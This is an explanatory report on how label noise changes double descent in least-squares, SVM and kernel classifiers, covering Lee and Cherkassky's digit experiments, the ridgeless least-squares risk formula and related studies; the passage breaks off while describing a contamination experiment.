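# How label noise changes double descent in linear and kernel classifiers

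## What are double descent and label noise?

Double descent is a pattern in how a machine-learning model's error on new data changes with the model's size. As the model grows, the error first falls, then rises to a peak at roughly the size where the model can just fit all of its training data, and then falls again. Older textbooks describe only the first fall and the rise. According to them, a model that is too small misses real structure, a model that is too large fits chance features of its sample, and the best size lies in between. But large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, and double descent is the usual way to reconcile this with the textbook account.

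Label noise means wrong labels in the data. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, name crowd-sourcing and web scraping as common sources, along with human error in fields that need experts, such as astronomy and medical diagnosis. A model that fits its training data perfectly also fits the wrong labels, so noise should matter most for models at and beyond the peak. Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, suspect that the good results reported for very large networks are due to large, clean datasets. Linear classifiers are a sensible place to start testing this, because they show double descent too and their mathematics is tractable.

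### Linear classifiers, random features and kernels

A binary classifier takes an input x, such as an image of a handwritten digit, and assigns it one of two labels, −1 or +1. A learning method picks the classifier using n labelled training examples. Training error is the share of those examples that the classifier gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong on new examples from the same source. Some papers instead plot squared error, the average of (y − f(x))², where y is the label and f(x) is the classifier's raw score before rounding to −1 or +1.

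A linear classifier describes each input by p numbers, its features z₁, …, z_p, and computes the score

f(x) = w₁z₁ + … + w_p z_p + b.

The sign of the score gives the label. Training adjusts only the weights w and the offset b.

Random features let an experimenter increase the size of such a model. For each feature, the experimenter draws a random vector v and keeps it fixed. A random ReLU feature is max(⟨v, x⟩, 0), the inner product of v and x with negative values set to zero. A random Fourier feature is a wave whose direction and frequency depend on v. The resulting model amounts to a two-layer neural network with a frozen first layer. The number of features p can range from ten to ten thousand on the same data, and the ratio γ = p/n measures the model's size relative to the amount of data.

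Least squares, one of several ways to choose the weights, minimises the squared error on the training set. With fewer features than examples, there is normally one best weight vector, and some error remains. With more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors reproduce every label exactly, so the method needs a further rule to choose among them. Minimum-norm least squares chooses the shortest, the one with the smallest ‖w‖² = w₁² + … + w_p². Without an offset, the solution is w = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹y, where Z is the matrix with one row of features per training example. The older literature calls this the pseudo-inverse solution. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights converges to the same solution.

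The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), or maximum-margin classifier, requires only that every training example lie on its label's side of the boundary, with yf(x) ≥ 1. It uses the shortest w that meets this requirement. The empty gap between the two classes has width 2/‖w‖, so the shortest weights give the widest gap. If no flat boundary separates the labels, the hard-margin SVM has no solution. The soft-margin SVM always has a solution because it lets yf(x) for example i fall short of 1 by an amount ξᵢ ≥ 0. It minimises ½‖w‖² + C(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ), where the constant C sets how heavily these shortfalls are penalised. Lee and Cherkassky use C = 64 throughout.

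As the number of random features p grows, a classifier built on them approaches a kernel classifier. The suitably scaled inner product of two inputs' feature vectors converges to a fixed function K(x, x′), the kernel, which measures how similar the two inputs are. Random Fourier features with normally distributed v lead to the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ²). A kernel classifier uses K directly instead of the features, and its score has the form f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x), with one coefficient for each training example. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) gives the minimum-norm solution that reproduces every label, α = K⁻¹y, where K now stands for the matrix of similarities between training examples. This solution exists as long as no two identical inputs have different labels. Its norm is measured in the kernel's function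 space, where the squared norm is αᵀKα, and replaces the length of a finite weight vector. For a kernel such as the Gaussian, a small norm corresponds to a smooth function. As p grows, the SVM on random features approaches an ordinary kernel SVM, and minimum-norm least squares approaches what the literature calls a least-squares SVM.

Interpolation means fitting the training data perfectly, including any wrong labels. For least squares this means zero squared error, and for a classifier such as the SVM it means zero training mistakes. A classifier can make no mistakes but still have squared error. For example, a score of 3 for an example labelled +1 is correct but has a squared error of 4. The kernel paper uses "interpolated" only for zero squared error and calls a classifier with zero training mistakes "overfitted".

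### The double descent curve

The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size at which interpolation is possible. For least squares it is p = n, or γ = 1, because n equations generally need n unknowns. An SVM reaches it when a flat boundary can separate the labels, which can happen at a much smaller model size. With 800 training digits, Lee and Cherkassky put the threshold near 100 features for the SVM and near 800 for least squares.

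Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known example of the whole curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They fitted random Fourier features by least squares to 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For small p, the test error followed the textbook U-shaped curve, falling in the first descent and then rising. It peaked at 10,000 features, equal to the number of examples, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Adding more features produced the second descent, which took the error below the bottom of the U. The Gaussian kernel machine, the limit of infinitely many features, outperformed every finite model.

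Test error falls again past the threshold, even though every model there fits the training data equally well. Belkin and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more interpolating solutions, so that the smallest weight norm among them is lower. In their example with ten data points on a line, a fit with 40 random ReLU features passes through all ten and has a weight norm of about 695, after scaling for the number of features. A fit with 4,000 features also passes through all ten, but its norm is about 159 and it is visibly smoother. At the threshold, there is almost no choice of solution, and small changes in the labels can shift the weights a lot.

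The definition of double descent does not require the second descent to end lower than the first. It did in the MNIST example, and Belkin and colleagues found this to be the usual outcome in their experiments, but the best model in the second descent can still perform worse than a much smaller one.

*The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, distinguishes model-wise double descent, where the peak appears as the model grows, from the sample-wise kind, where it appears as the training set grows, and the epoch-wise kind, where it appears during training. When p is fixed and larger than n, adding training data can increase the test error because it brings the model closer to its threshold.

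### Where the idea came from

Some researchers knew of the peak three decades before it got its present name. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A brief prehistory of double descent*, trace it to 1989, when F. Vallet, J.-G. Cailton and Ph. Refregier trained pseudo-inverse classifiers on artificial data and found double descent as the number of examples changed. In a conference paper from the same year, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, the three reported that the pseudo-inverse classifier could do very well on the patterns it had learned but rather badly on new ones. They connected this with the spread of the eigenvalues of the patterns' covariance matrix (roughly, how unevenly the data vary in different directions) and proposed two remedies, a linear one and a two-layer network.

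Theory followed within a year, when Manfred Opper and co-workers proved in 1990 that, in particular settings and in the limit of very large models, the pseudo-inverse solution improves as soon as one moves away from the peak. Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin showed in 1998 that adding random features could improve a classifier at p = n. In 2000, Duin published the first real-data curves of error against number of features that look much like modern double descent curves. The usual term in this literature was "peaking".

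In the early experiments of Duin and Skurichina, the linear SVM showed no peak, and theoretical work on the closely related "perceptron of optimal stability" also found no peak. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, cite later work that does find one with a squared version of the SVM's loss, typically where there are more examples than features. So the loss function affects both whether a peak appears and where.

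Belkin and colleagues introduced the name "double descent" in a 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They showed the curve in models other than the pseudo-inverse classifier, including two-layer neural networks and random forests. They thought earlier researchers had overlooked the pattern for three reasons. Classical statistics usually fixes a small set of features in advance. Regularisation, which is any method that keeps a model from fitting the data too closely, flattens the peak. Random features were first used as a substitute for kernels that needed less computation, and this was worthwhile only when p was far below n. Loog and colleagues wrote their letter to object that the pattern had not been overlooked, but the three reasons still seem to explain why few people outside a small circle had noticed it.

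### Conventions for label noise

In the simplest kind of label noise, each label is wrong with probability ρ, called the flip rate, independently of the input and of every other label. With two classes, ρ must be below 1/2, because at 1/2 the labels carry no information about the truth, as Dana Angluin and Philip Laird noted in 1988.

Many papers corrupt labels in a slightly different way. They select a fraction ε of the examples and give each a new label drawn at random from all the classes, including the original one. With two classes, half of the selected examples get their old label back, so ρ = ε/2. With ten classes, only a tenth do, so ρ = 0.9ε. "20% label noise" can therefore mean that 20%, 18% or 10% of the labels are wrong. The kernel paper of Belkin and colleagues mixes the two conventions. It proves that randomly relabelling a clean two-class problem gives the best possible classifier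 an error of ε/2, but it reports an optimal error of 1% after adding 1% noise to an artificial dataset with well-separated classes. That error fits ρ = 1%, whereas ε = 1% would give 0.5%.

Some error is unavoidable even without flipped labels. If the two classes overlap, some inputs could belong to either, so even a classifier built from the exact distribution will make mistakes. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach. For two equally common classes that follow bell curves of equal width, with centers two standard deviations apart, it is about 15.9% before any labels are flipped.

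### Clean and noisy test error

When training labels contain errors, there are two ways to score a classifier on new data. Clean test error compares its predictions with the true labels. Noisy test error compares them with labels corrupted in the same way as the training labels. Toner and Storkey illustrate the difference with eight pictures from a web search for chihuahuas, four of which show muffins. A classifier that tells the two apart perfectly has a clean accuracy of 100% and a noisy accuracy of 50%.

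For symmetric flips there is an exact conversion. Call the clean test error e. A prediction disagrees with the noisy label in two cases. Either the prediction is wrong and the label did not flip, which has probability e(1 − ρ), or the prediction is right and the label did flip, which has probability (1 − e)ρ. The sum is

noisy test error = e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

A classifier with 5% clean error has a noisy error of 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 14% when scored on labels with ρ = 10%. Most of that 14% comes from the label noise rather than the classifier.

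| Flip rate ρ | Clean error 0% | Clean error 5% | Clean error 20% | Clean error 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 23% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 23% | 32% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 41% | 44% | 50% |

Since 1 − 2ρ is positive, the noisy error can never fall below ρ. Training error can, because a model can fit the flipped labels in its training set, but it cannot predict the flips in the test set, which are independent of the training data. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with eight equally likely points in two classes, where each label flips with probability 25%. A classifier trained on eight examples can fit them all, including the flips, and ends up with a clean error of 25%. By the formula, its noisy error is 37.5%. With 32 examples, the same points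 appear repeatedly with conflicting labels. The lowest achievable training error is then 25%, and the classifier that achieves it predicts the majority label at each point and makes no clean errors.

The conversion keeps models in the same order, so a curve measured on noisy labels has its peak and its lowest point at the same model sizes as the clean curve. The noisy curve sits higher and looks flatter, because label noise shrinks the differences between models. Two classifiers with clean errors of 5% and 20% are 15 points apart on true labels, 12 points apart at ρ = 10%, and only 3 points apart at ρ = 40%. This holds only for symmetric flips. If one class's labels are flipped more often than the other's, the noisy error also depends on which class the mistakes fall in. The floor at ρ applies to the expected error. On 2,000 test examples with ρ = 10%, a perfect classifier would have a measured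 error of 10%, give or take about 0.7 points, so a measured curve can dip slightly below ρ by chance.

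## What happens to the error curves when training labels are corrupted?

Lee and Cherkassky randomly corrupted some of the training labels in a small set of digit images and plotted the double descent curve at each noise level. For both least squares and the SVM, the second descent got worse as the noise grew. With noisy labels, the best model from the first descent beat the large models that fitted every label. The two methods differed in where the interpolation threshold moved and in whether the clean data showed double descent.

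### The experiment

Lee and Cherkassky trained classifiers to tell 5s from 8s in MNIST, using 800 training images (400 of each digit) and 2,000 test images. They scaled the grey values in each 28 × 28 image to lie between 0 and 1. They then turned each image into p random ReLU features, drawing the random vectors v uniformly from the range −1 to 1, and rescaled the features to lie between −1 and 1. On these features they trained a least-squares classifier, with the minimum-norm solution once p exceeded 800, and an SVM with C = 64. They varied only p and the noise level. Random Fourier features gave similar curves on clean data, but Lee and Cherkassky used only ReLU features to compare levels of label noise.

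They describe the noise as "randomly corrupted class labels", which fits either of the usual conventions. One of their noise levels is 5%. If that is the flip rate ρ, about 40 of the 800 training labels are wrong. If it is the share of labels redrawn at random from the two classes, ρ is 2.5% and about 20 are wrong.

Lee and Cherkassky present almost all of their results as plots. The only test error they state in the text for these linear models is 3.7% (74 mistakes in 2,000 images), for least squares with 2,000 features on clean data. For noisy labels, they report which way a curve moved and which model did better, but give no figures for the size of these changes and differences.

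### Where the threshold goes

For least squares, the threshold stayed near 800 features at every noise level. This is expected because the threshold depends on the number of equations and unknowns, which corrupting labels doesn't change.

The same rule explains a second experiment, in which Lee and Cherkassky fixed the model at 500 or 1,500 features and varied the number of training examples. The threshold then falls at about 500 or 1,500 examples. Near this point, extra data can make the model worse. Lee and Cherkassky attribute this to the weights, which are shorter when the training set is smaller and the model is therefore further past its threshold.

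The SVM's threshold, by contrast, was near 100 features on clean data and increased with label noise. A 5 labelled as an 8 usually lies among other 5s, so a boundary that separates the labels has to bend around it in the original image space, which takes more features.

However many labels are wrong, the SVM's threshold cannot move beyond about 800 features. By that point, least squares can reproduce every training label (−1 or +1) exactly, so its weights already separate the classes. The threshold for this dataset therefore has to lie between roughly 100 and 800 features.

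Noise can therefore move an SVM of fixed size from one side of the threshold to the other. An SVM with slightly more than 100 features interpolates the clean data, but after enough corruption it can no longer fit all of its labels and may be close to the peak. A least-squares model with the same number of features is well short of its threshold in both cases. A recent review, *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning*, lists label noise among the factors that strongly affect the peak's location and height. In the digit experiment, label noise changed the peak's location for the SVM but not for least squares.

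### What happens to the two descents

On clean data, Lee and Cherkassky saw "no visible first descent at all" for the SVM. They probably mean that the error never rose on the way to its lowest level, so no peak divided the fall into a first and a second descent. The error must still have fallen, since a classifier with two or three random features would surely do worse than one with fifty. With noisy labels, the SVM's error curve had a peak and both descents. Least squares showed both descents on clean and noisy data.

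So on this task, label noise seems to have created the SVM's double descent curve, whereas least squares already had one and the noise only changed it. Because the same SVM can have a peak or not depending on the labels, the missing peak in Duin and Skurichina's early experiments with the linear SVM may not be a fixed property of the method.

Past the threshold, the error curves of both methods became higher and flatter as the noise increased. A large model still improved on a model at the peak, but by less. The weight norm also rose with the noise, and Lee and Cherkassky use this to explain the higher error, through a bound on test error that depends on the norm. With constants that matched the clean curves, the bound underestimated the test error once they added 5% noise, most of all in the second descent. This suggests that even a low level of noise hurt the interpolating models more than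 the small ones.

With noisy labels, the models in the second descent did worse than the best model in the first, whereas in the MNIST experiment of Belkin and colleagues they did better. Lee and Cherkassky present their result as contrary to the popular view that the second descent usually gives better models. It does contradict that view as a general rule, but not the earlier experiment, which used all ten digits, more than ten times as many images and no added noise.

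The comparison also somewhat favors small models, because the best first-descent model is chosen as the lowest point on the measured test curve. In practice, one would have to find that size with a separate validation set and would sometimes miss it. Very large models don't require this search, since their error changes slowly with size. Picking the lowest of many measured values also makes the chosen model look slightly better than it is, because some of its advantage is luck. With an error near 3.7%, chance alone moves a score on 2,000 test images by about 0.4 points either way. These effects might explain a gap of half a point between the two descents, but not a gap of several points.

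### Were the test labels corrupted too?

Lee and Cherkassky do not state whether they corrupted the test labels as well as the training labels. Their theory gives some reason to think they did, since the bound they compare with the measured curves applies to test data from the same source as the training data, so if the training labels are noisy, the test labels should be too. But many experimenters corrupt only the training set, and "digits data with randomly corrupted class labels" could describe either procedure.

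The answer changes how to read the height of the curves. Take the least-squares classifier with a clean error of 3.7%, and suppose that training on noisy labels did it no harm whatsoever. Scored on test labels with a flip rate of 5%, it would have an error of

0.05 + 0.90 × 0.037 = 8.3%.

At a flip rate of 10%, the figure would be 13.0%. If the test labels were noisy, much of the rise between noise levels could come from scoring against those labels, and the plots would overstate the damage to the classifier.

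Scoring against noisy labels could also cause some of the flattening. At a flip rate of 5%, it would reduce the depth of the second descent by a tenth, too little to explain a marked flattening, but at 20% it would reduce it by two fifths.

The remaining findings do not depend on whether the test labels were also corrupted. Sampling error aside, noisy test labels do not change the ranking of the models, so they cannot put the second descent above the best first-descent model if it wasn't there already, or add a bump to the SVM's curve. The thresholds come from training error and the norms from the weights, and neither involves the test set. The ranking of small and large models is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many points of accuracy were lost to the noise. All of this assumes symmetric flips, which is the natural reading of "randomly corrupted", though the paper does not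 specify this either.

### Noisy pixels and other images

In a separate experiment on the same digits, Lee and Cherkassky added noise to the images, changing each pixel by a random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the strongest noise typically shifts a pixel by about a fifth of the range. They report that the bound followed the measured curves well at all three levels, with the same constants they recommend for noisy labels.

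Pixel noise, unlike label noise, leaves the training labels correct. A grainy picture of a 5 is still labeled 5, so a model that fits all 800 training labels has not had to learn anything false. The noise raises the lowest possible error only to the extent that it makes some 5s look like 8s, and a person can usually still read a grainy digit because the errors in hundreds of separate pixels partly cancel out. Each image has only one label, so nothing offsets a flipped label, and a model that interpolates has to reproduce it. For least squares, pixel noise should leave the interpolation threshold at about 800, since there are still 800 equations to solve.

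Lee and Cherkassky base their conclusion about the two descents only on the experiment with corrupted labels. Testing whether pixel noise alone can also push the second descent above the first would help separate the effect of wrong labels from that of a harder task.

They also report similar results on other datasets. One task was to tell cats from automobiles in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, again with 800 training and 2,000 test images, random ReLU features and least squares. This makes it less likely that the double descent curve, or the fit of the bound, is specific to handwritten digits. They describe no label corruption for the photographs, though, so the test adds little support for the findings on noise, which are based on the 5s and 8s.

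### How far the results reach

With C fixed at 64, the soft-margin SVM may misclassify a training example even when a hyperplane could separate the classes. If this happened often, the SVM's measured threshold would partly reflect the choice of C.

The soft-margin and hard-margin SVMs have the same solution unless one of the hard-margin coefficients exceeds C. These coefficients are the αᵢ in w = Σ αᵢyᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the feature vector of example i and every αᵢ is at least zero. They add up to ‖w‖², with half of the total in each class, so none can be larger than ‖w‖²/2. With C = 64, the two SVMs are therefore identical whenever the hard-margin solution has a squared norm of 128 or less.

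For large models on clean data, this condition holds easily. The least-squares classifier with 2,000 features has a squared norm of 3.3, and because it fits every label exactly, it also meets the SVM's requirement that yf(x) ≥ 1. The hard-margin SVM uses the smallest-norm weights that meet this requirement, so its squared norm is at most about 3.3. The choice of C can matter only where the norm is much larger, near the threshold and at high noise, which is also where the SVM's curve changed most. A smaller C would let the SVM leave some of the flipped labels unfitted, and might well lower the peak and improve the large models. The experiment compares small models with large models that fit nearly everything, and a practitioner who tuned C for each model size could get different results.

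The training set is also small, fixed at 800 images throughout the noise experiment. The experiment therefore shows the effect of cleaner labels at only one sample size, while Lee and Cherkassky's conjecture about very large networks concerns datasets that are both clean and large. Testing both conditions together would require repeating the noisy curves with, say, 8,000 images to see whether the second descent recovers. The experiment uses only linear classifiers on fixed features. Lee and Cherkassky did train multilayer networks on the digits, but they deliberately restricted those tests to data with well-separated classes and little noise.

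The results described here come from their 2022 paper. Vladimir Cherkassky's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists two 2024 journal articles in which the pair returned to the subject: *Understanding Double Descent Using VC-Theoretical Framework*, in an IEEE journal on neural networks, and *To understand double descent, we need to understand VC theory*, in *Neural Networks*.

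## Why does label noise raise the peak for least squares?

The test error of least squares peaks at p = n because the model has just enough features there to fit every training label exactly. Some combinations of features hardly vary across the training set, and fitting the labels through those combinations takes very large weights, which produce large errors on new inputs. Label noise raises the peak because wrong labels add to the part of the labels that only such large weights can fit.

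### How an exact fit magnifies a wrong label

Suppose two training examples have features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and both are labelled +1. Least squares without an offset fits them with the weights (1, 0). If the second label is flipped to −1, the first example still requires w₁ = 1, but the second now requires w₁ + 0.1w₂ = −1, so w₂ = −20. The score of a new input with features (1, 1) falls from 1 to −19.

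An extra feature makes the flip much less harmful. Suppose a third feature is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second. The minimum-norm solution still fits both labels, including the wrong one, but its weights are now about (1, −0.2, −2). The new input, whose third feature is 0, gets a score of 0.8 and stays in the right class.

The same thing happens at any size, and the singular values of the feature matrix Z measure it. Each singular value sᵢ belongs to a direction vᵢ in weight space and a pattern uᵢ of scores across the n training examples. One unit of weight along vᵢ changes the training scores by sᵢuᵢ. To reproduce the part of the labels that lies along uᵢ, least squares therefore has to divide by sᵢ:

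w = (u₁·y / s₁)v₁ + (u₂·y / s₂)v₂ + …

The sum runs over the nonzero singular values, and the formula holds on both sides of the threshold. In the two-example case, the smaller singular value is about 0.07. The flip changes the labels by about 1.4 along the pattern for that singular value, and dividing 1.4 by 0.07 gives the 20 that appeared in the weights.

Independent label noise of variance σ² adds a random term of variance σ² to every uᵢ·y. Dividing by sᵢ gives the weight along vᵢ a variance of σ²/sᵢ². Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, traces the interpolation peak to this division, because a matrix with p close to n is nearly singular and the smallest sᵢ contribute most of the total variance.

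For independent features of unit variance, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range of the singular values in large samples. The smallest nonzero sᵢ²/n is close to (1 − √γ)², which falls from 0.086 at γ = 0.5 to 0.0026 at γ = 0.9 and zero at γ = 1, then rises to 0.17 at γ = 2. In a finite square matrix, the smallest singular value is typically small but not exactly zero. With 800 examples and 800 features, the singular values typically run from around 0.02 to around 57.

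Least-squares classifiers recover past the threshold because the training examples become easier to tell apart. When the number of features p is at least the number of examples n, each example's feature vector generally has a component orthogonal to all the other examples. The model can use this component to fit that example's label without changing its predictions for the others. At p = n, the component lies in a one-dimensional space and is often very short. At p = 2n, that space has n + 1 dimensions.

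### The risk formula

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out how these effects add up. In their simplest model, the label is a number

y = x·β + ε,

where x holds the p features, β holds the true weights, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The features are independent with mean zero and variance 1, a case known as isotropic because no direction in feature space varies more than any other. The signal strength is r² = ‖β‖². The risk R is the average squared difference between the fitted score x·w and the true signal x·β on new inputs, so it leaves out the noise in the test labels themselves. As n and p grow with p/n tending to γ, the minimum-norm solution has the risk

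R = σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

R = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

The r² term is bias, the signal that the model misses regardless of the noise. Below the threshold, the training examples span all p dimensions, and least squares recovers β correctly on average. Above it, the n examples span only an n-dimensional subspace, and the minimum-norm solution lies within that subspace. A random n-dimensional subspace captures on average a fraction n/p = 1/γ of the squared length of β, so the model misses the remaining r²(1 − 1/γ).

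The σ² terms add up to the variance, which is σ² times the sum of all the 1/sᵢ². With Gaussian features, the average of this sum can be computed exactly. Above the threshold, each example contributes one divided by the squared length of the part of its feature vector that is orthogonal to all the other examples. This squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom, so its reciprocal averages 1/(p − n − 1). Adding up n examples gives n/(p − n − 1), which tends to 1/(γ − 1) as n and p grow with p/n = γ fixed. Below the threshold, features and examples swap roles, and the average is p/(n − p − 1), which tends to γ/(1 − γ).

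In *Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020) proved the exact version for any finite n and p. The expected risk is infinite when p is within one of n. The risk is finite on any one training set, but the average over all possible training sets is infinite because rare sets have a singular value extremely close to zero.

With 800 examples, the variance is about 9σ² at 720 features, 10σ² at 880, σ² at 1,600 and 0.11σ² at 8,000. Label noise affects the risk only through the variance, so doubling σ² doubles the variance at every model size and does not change the bias. If σ² is zero, the peak disappears, and the risk is zero up to the threshold and rises slowly towards r² beyond it.

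Noise also widens the range of γ over which least squares does worse than the zero model, which ignores its input and always gives a score of zero. The zero model has a risk of r², and Hastie and colleagues express the range in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = r²/σ². For an SNR above 1, the range runs from SNR/(SNR + 1) to SNR/(SNR − 1), which is 0.83 to 1.25 at an SNR of 5 and 0.67 to 2 at an SNR of 2. At an SNR of 1 or less, the range has no upper end, and no interpolating model beats the zero model.

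The formula assumes isotropic features, which are an idealisation, but Hastie and colleagues found the same limiting risk for random features made with one class of "purely nonlinear" activation functions. The random ReLU features in the digit experiment are outside that class, and image features vary much more in some directions than in others, so we should not expect the formula to predict the height of that experiment's curves.

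### From squared error to wrong classifications

A classifier uses only the sign of the score, so a large squared error need not mean many mistakes. In *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification*, Kini and Thrampoulidis (2020) derived the classification error of least squares trained on labels of −1 and +1. Their labels follow a logistic model, in which inputs near the boundary are more likely to get the label that is less likely for that input. Flipping labels at a fixed rate instead gives a simple worked example. Its figures were calculated for this report and are not published results.

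Let the features x be independent standard normal variables, and let β have length 1. The true label is the sign of x·β, and each training label is wrong with probability ρ. The best linear approximation to the noisy label is a(x·β), where

a = (1 − 2ρ)√(2/π).

The factor √(2/π) is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, and the label flips multiply it by 1 − 2ρ. The labels have variance 1. The linear part accounts for a² of this variance, and the remaining 1 − a² acts as the noise variance σ².

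The fitted boundary and the true one are both flat and pass through the origin. If the angle between w and β is θ, they disagree on a share θ/π of all inputs, because a Gaussian input is equally likely to point in any direction. The clean test error is therefore arccos(c)/π, where c is the cosine of the angle:

c = a / √(a² + (1 − a²)γ/(1 − γ)) for γ < 1,

c = (a/γ) / √(a²/γ + (1 − a²)/(γ − 1)) for γ > 1.

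In each fraction, the numerator is the component of w along β, and the denominator is the length of w. The noise makes w longer, mostly in directions perpendicular to β.

At γ = 0.5, the first formula reduces to c = a. With clean labels, c is 0.798, so the angle is 37 degrees and the error is 37/180, or about 21%.

| γ | ρ = 0 | ρ = 10% | ρ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.9% | 12.2% | 17.5% |
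| 0.25 | 13.1% | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| 0.5 | 20.6% | 28.0% | 34.1% |
| 0.9 | 36.8% | 41.4% | 44.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 38.5% | 42.6% | 45.1% |
| 1.5 | 33.5% | 38.5% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| 3 | 36.1% | 39.5% | 42.5% |
| 10 | 42.0% | 43.7% | 45.4% |
| Best above 1 | 33.4% (γ = 1.60) | 38.3% (γ = 1.77) | 41.8% (γ = 1.88) |

The table has no first descent because every model in it has all the useful features. A first descent does appear when small models omit some of them. The table is easiest to read with p fixed and n changing. A value of γ = 0.1 means ten examples per feature, and γ = 10 means ten features per example.

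The top of the peak is 50% in every column. Kini and Thrampoulidis proved that the error tends to 1/2 at p = n however strong the signal is, because the noise part of w grows without limit and its direction has nothing to do with β. So more noise cannot raise the top of the classification error peak in this limit, but it raises the error everywhere else and widens the peak. With clean labels, the error near the threshold exceeds 40% only for γ between about 0.94 and 1.07. At ρ = 10%, the range is 0.87 to 1.24. At ρ = 20%, the error rises above 40% at γ = 0.74 and stays above it for all larger γ.

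In experiments, label noise can still raise the measured peak, because a finite dataset or a grid of model sizes that skips p = n usually puts that peak somewhat below 50%. A coarse grid is also more likely to include a model size within the peak when the peak is wider.

Label noise also makes the second descent shallower. From the peak to the lowest point after it, the test error falls by 16.6 percentage points with clean labels, 11.7 at ρ = 10% and 8.2 at ρ = 20%. The test labels are clean in all three cases, so errors in them don't contribute to this change. The lowest point is at γ = 1 + √(1 − a²), which moves towards 2 as the noise increases.

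Squared error ranks these models differently from classification error. At ρ = 10% the signal-to-noise ratio a²/(1 − a²) is 0.69, so every interpolating model has a higher squared error than a model that always gives a score of zero. Yet the best of them classifies 62% of new inputs correctly. Even with clean labels, the squared error in the second descent is lowest at γ = 4.1, where the classification error is about 38%, compared with 33% at γ = 1.6. The two measures disagree because shorter weights can lower the squared error by keeping extreme scores small, while the classification error depends only on the direction of the weights.

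### Why clean labels still give a peak

The first column of the table has a peak even though none of its labels are wrong. The true label is a step function, −1 on one side of the boundary and +1 on the other. No linear score can match a step everywhere, and the best one accounts for 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of the labels. Once p reaches n, least squares fits every label exactly, so it also fits the other 36%, which the small singular values magnify just as they would random errors.

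Flipped labels add to the existing noise. The unexplained share rises from 36% without flips to 59% at ρ = 10% and 77% at ρ = 20%, which multiplies the variance near the threshold by 1.6 and 2.1, respectively. Unlike the noise ε in the regression model, flips also weaken the signal, lowering a from 0.80 to 0.64 at ρ = 10% and 0.48 at ρ = 20%.

This explains why Lee and Cherkassky saw a least-squares peak on clean digits, and why the ten-digit MNIST classifier had no predictive ability at its threshold even without added noise. It also suggests that the peak without added noise should be small when the features can account for nearly all of the labels. An experiment from November 2026 includes such a case.

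### Measuring the variance directly

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, fitted random ReLU features by minimum-norm least squares, using 512 training examples and between 16 and 4,096 features. In the artificial task, the label depended on one input variable and not on the other 16. Noise flipped 20% of the labels for half of the inputs and 10% for the other half, so the average ρ was 15%. For each model size, Nikolaou drew 40 independent training sets and recorded the excess risk, which is the test error minus the Bayes error.

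The excess risk was 0.034 at 64 features, 0.33 at 528 features and 0.099 at 4,096. Random guessing would have given an excess risk of 0.35 on this task, so the model at the peak was barely better than guessing on new inputs.

Nikolaou also measured how much the prediction for a given input depended on which of the 40 training sets the model had seen, using the entropy of the predicted class. This entropy is 0 bits if all 40 models agree and 1 bit if they split evenly. It was 0.26 bits at 64 features, 0.98 at the peak (528 features) and 0.57 at 4,096 features. This is good evidence that variance causes the peak, because a new training set from the same source changed the predictions there almost as much as choosing each class at random would.

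Nikolaou also ran the experiment with clean labels. Choosing at random among eight model sizes at or beyond the threshold, rather than taking the best, raised test error by 0.0018 on the clean artificial task and by 0.124 on the noisy one, so nearly all of that peak came from label noise. On a set of handwritten digits with 629 training examples, the increase was 0.13 with clean labels and 0.23 with 20% noise. On a smaller medical dataset with 199 examples, it hardly changed, from 0.098 to 0.102. These figures understate the total effect of noise because they subtract the best model's error, which noise also raises. At the peak, the error with noisy labels was 88% on the ten digits, where guessing gives about 90%, and 47% on the two-class medical data.

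A small ridge penalty removed the peak in all three noisy tasks. Ridge regression minimises the squared training error plus λ‖w‖², which replaces 1/sᵢ with sᵢ/(sᵢ² + λ) in the formula for w. The two factors are almost equal for large singular values, but as sᵢ approaches zero, the new one approaches zero instead of infinity, and it never exceeds 1/(2√λ). The removal of the peak fits the explanation well, because a small penalty changes little besides the division by tiny singular values.

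### What happens with extreme contamination

Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, simulated much more severe errors. The task was regression rather than classification, with 50 training examples and between 5 and 5,000 features, of which at most 20 affected the label. Werner contaminated 10%, 25% or 50% of the training labels by adding 100 to each. In separate runs, Werner contaminated the features instead, by adding 100 to a tenth of the entries in the chosen examples. The test data were always clean. Signal-to-noise ratios before contamination ranged from 0.1 to 5, and Werner repeated every setting 500 times.

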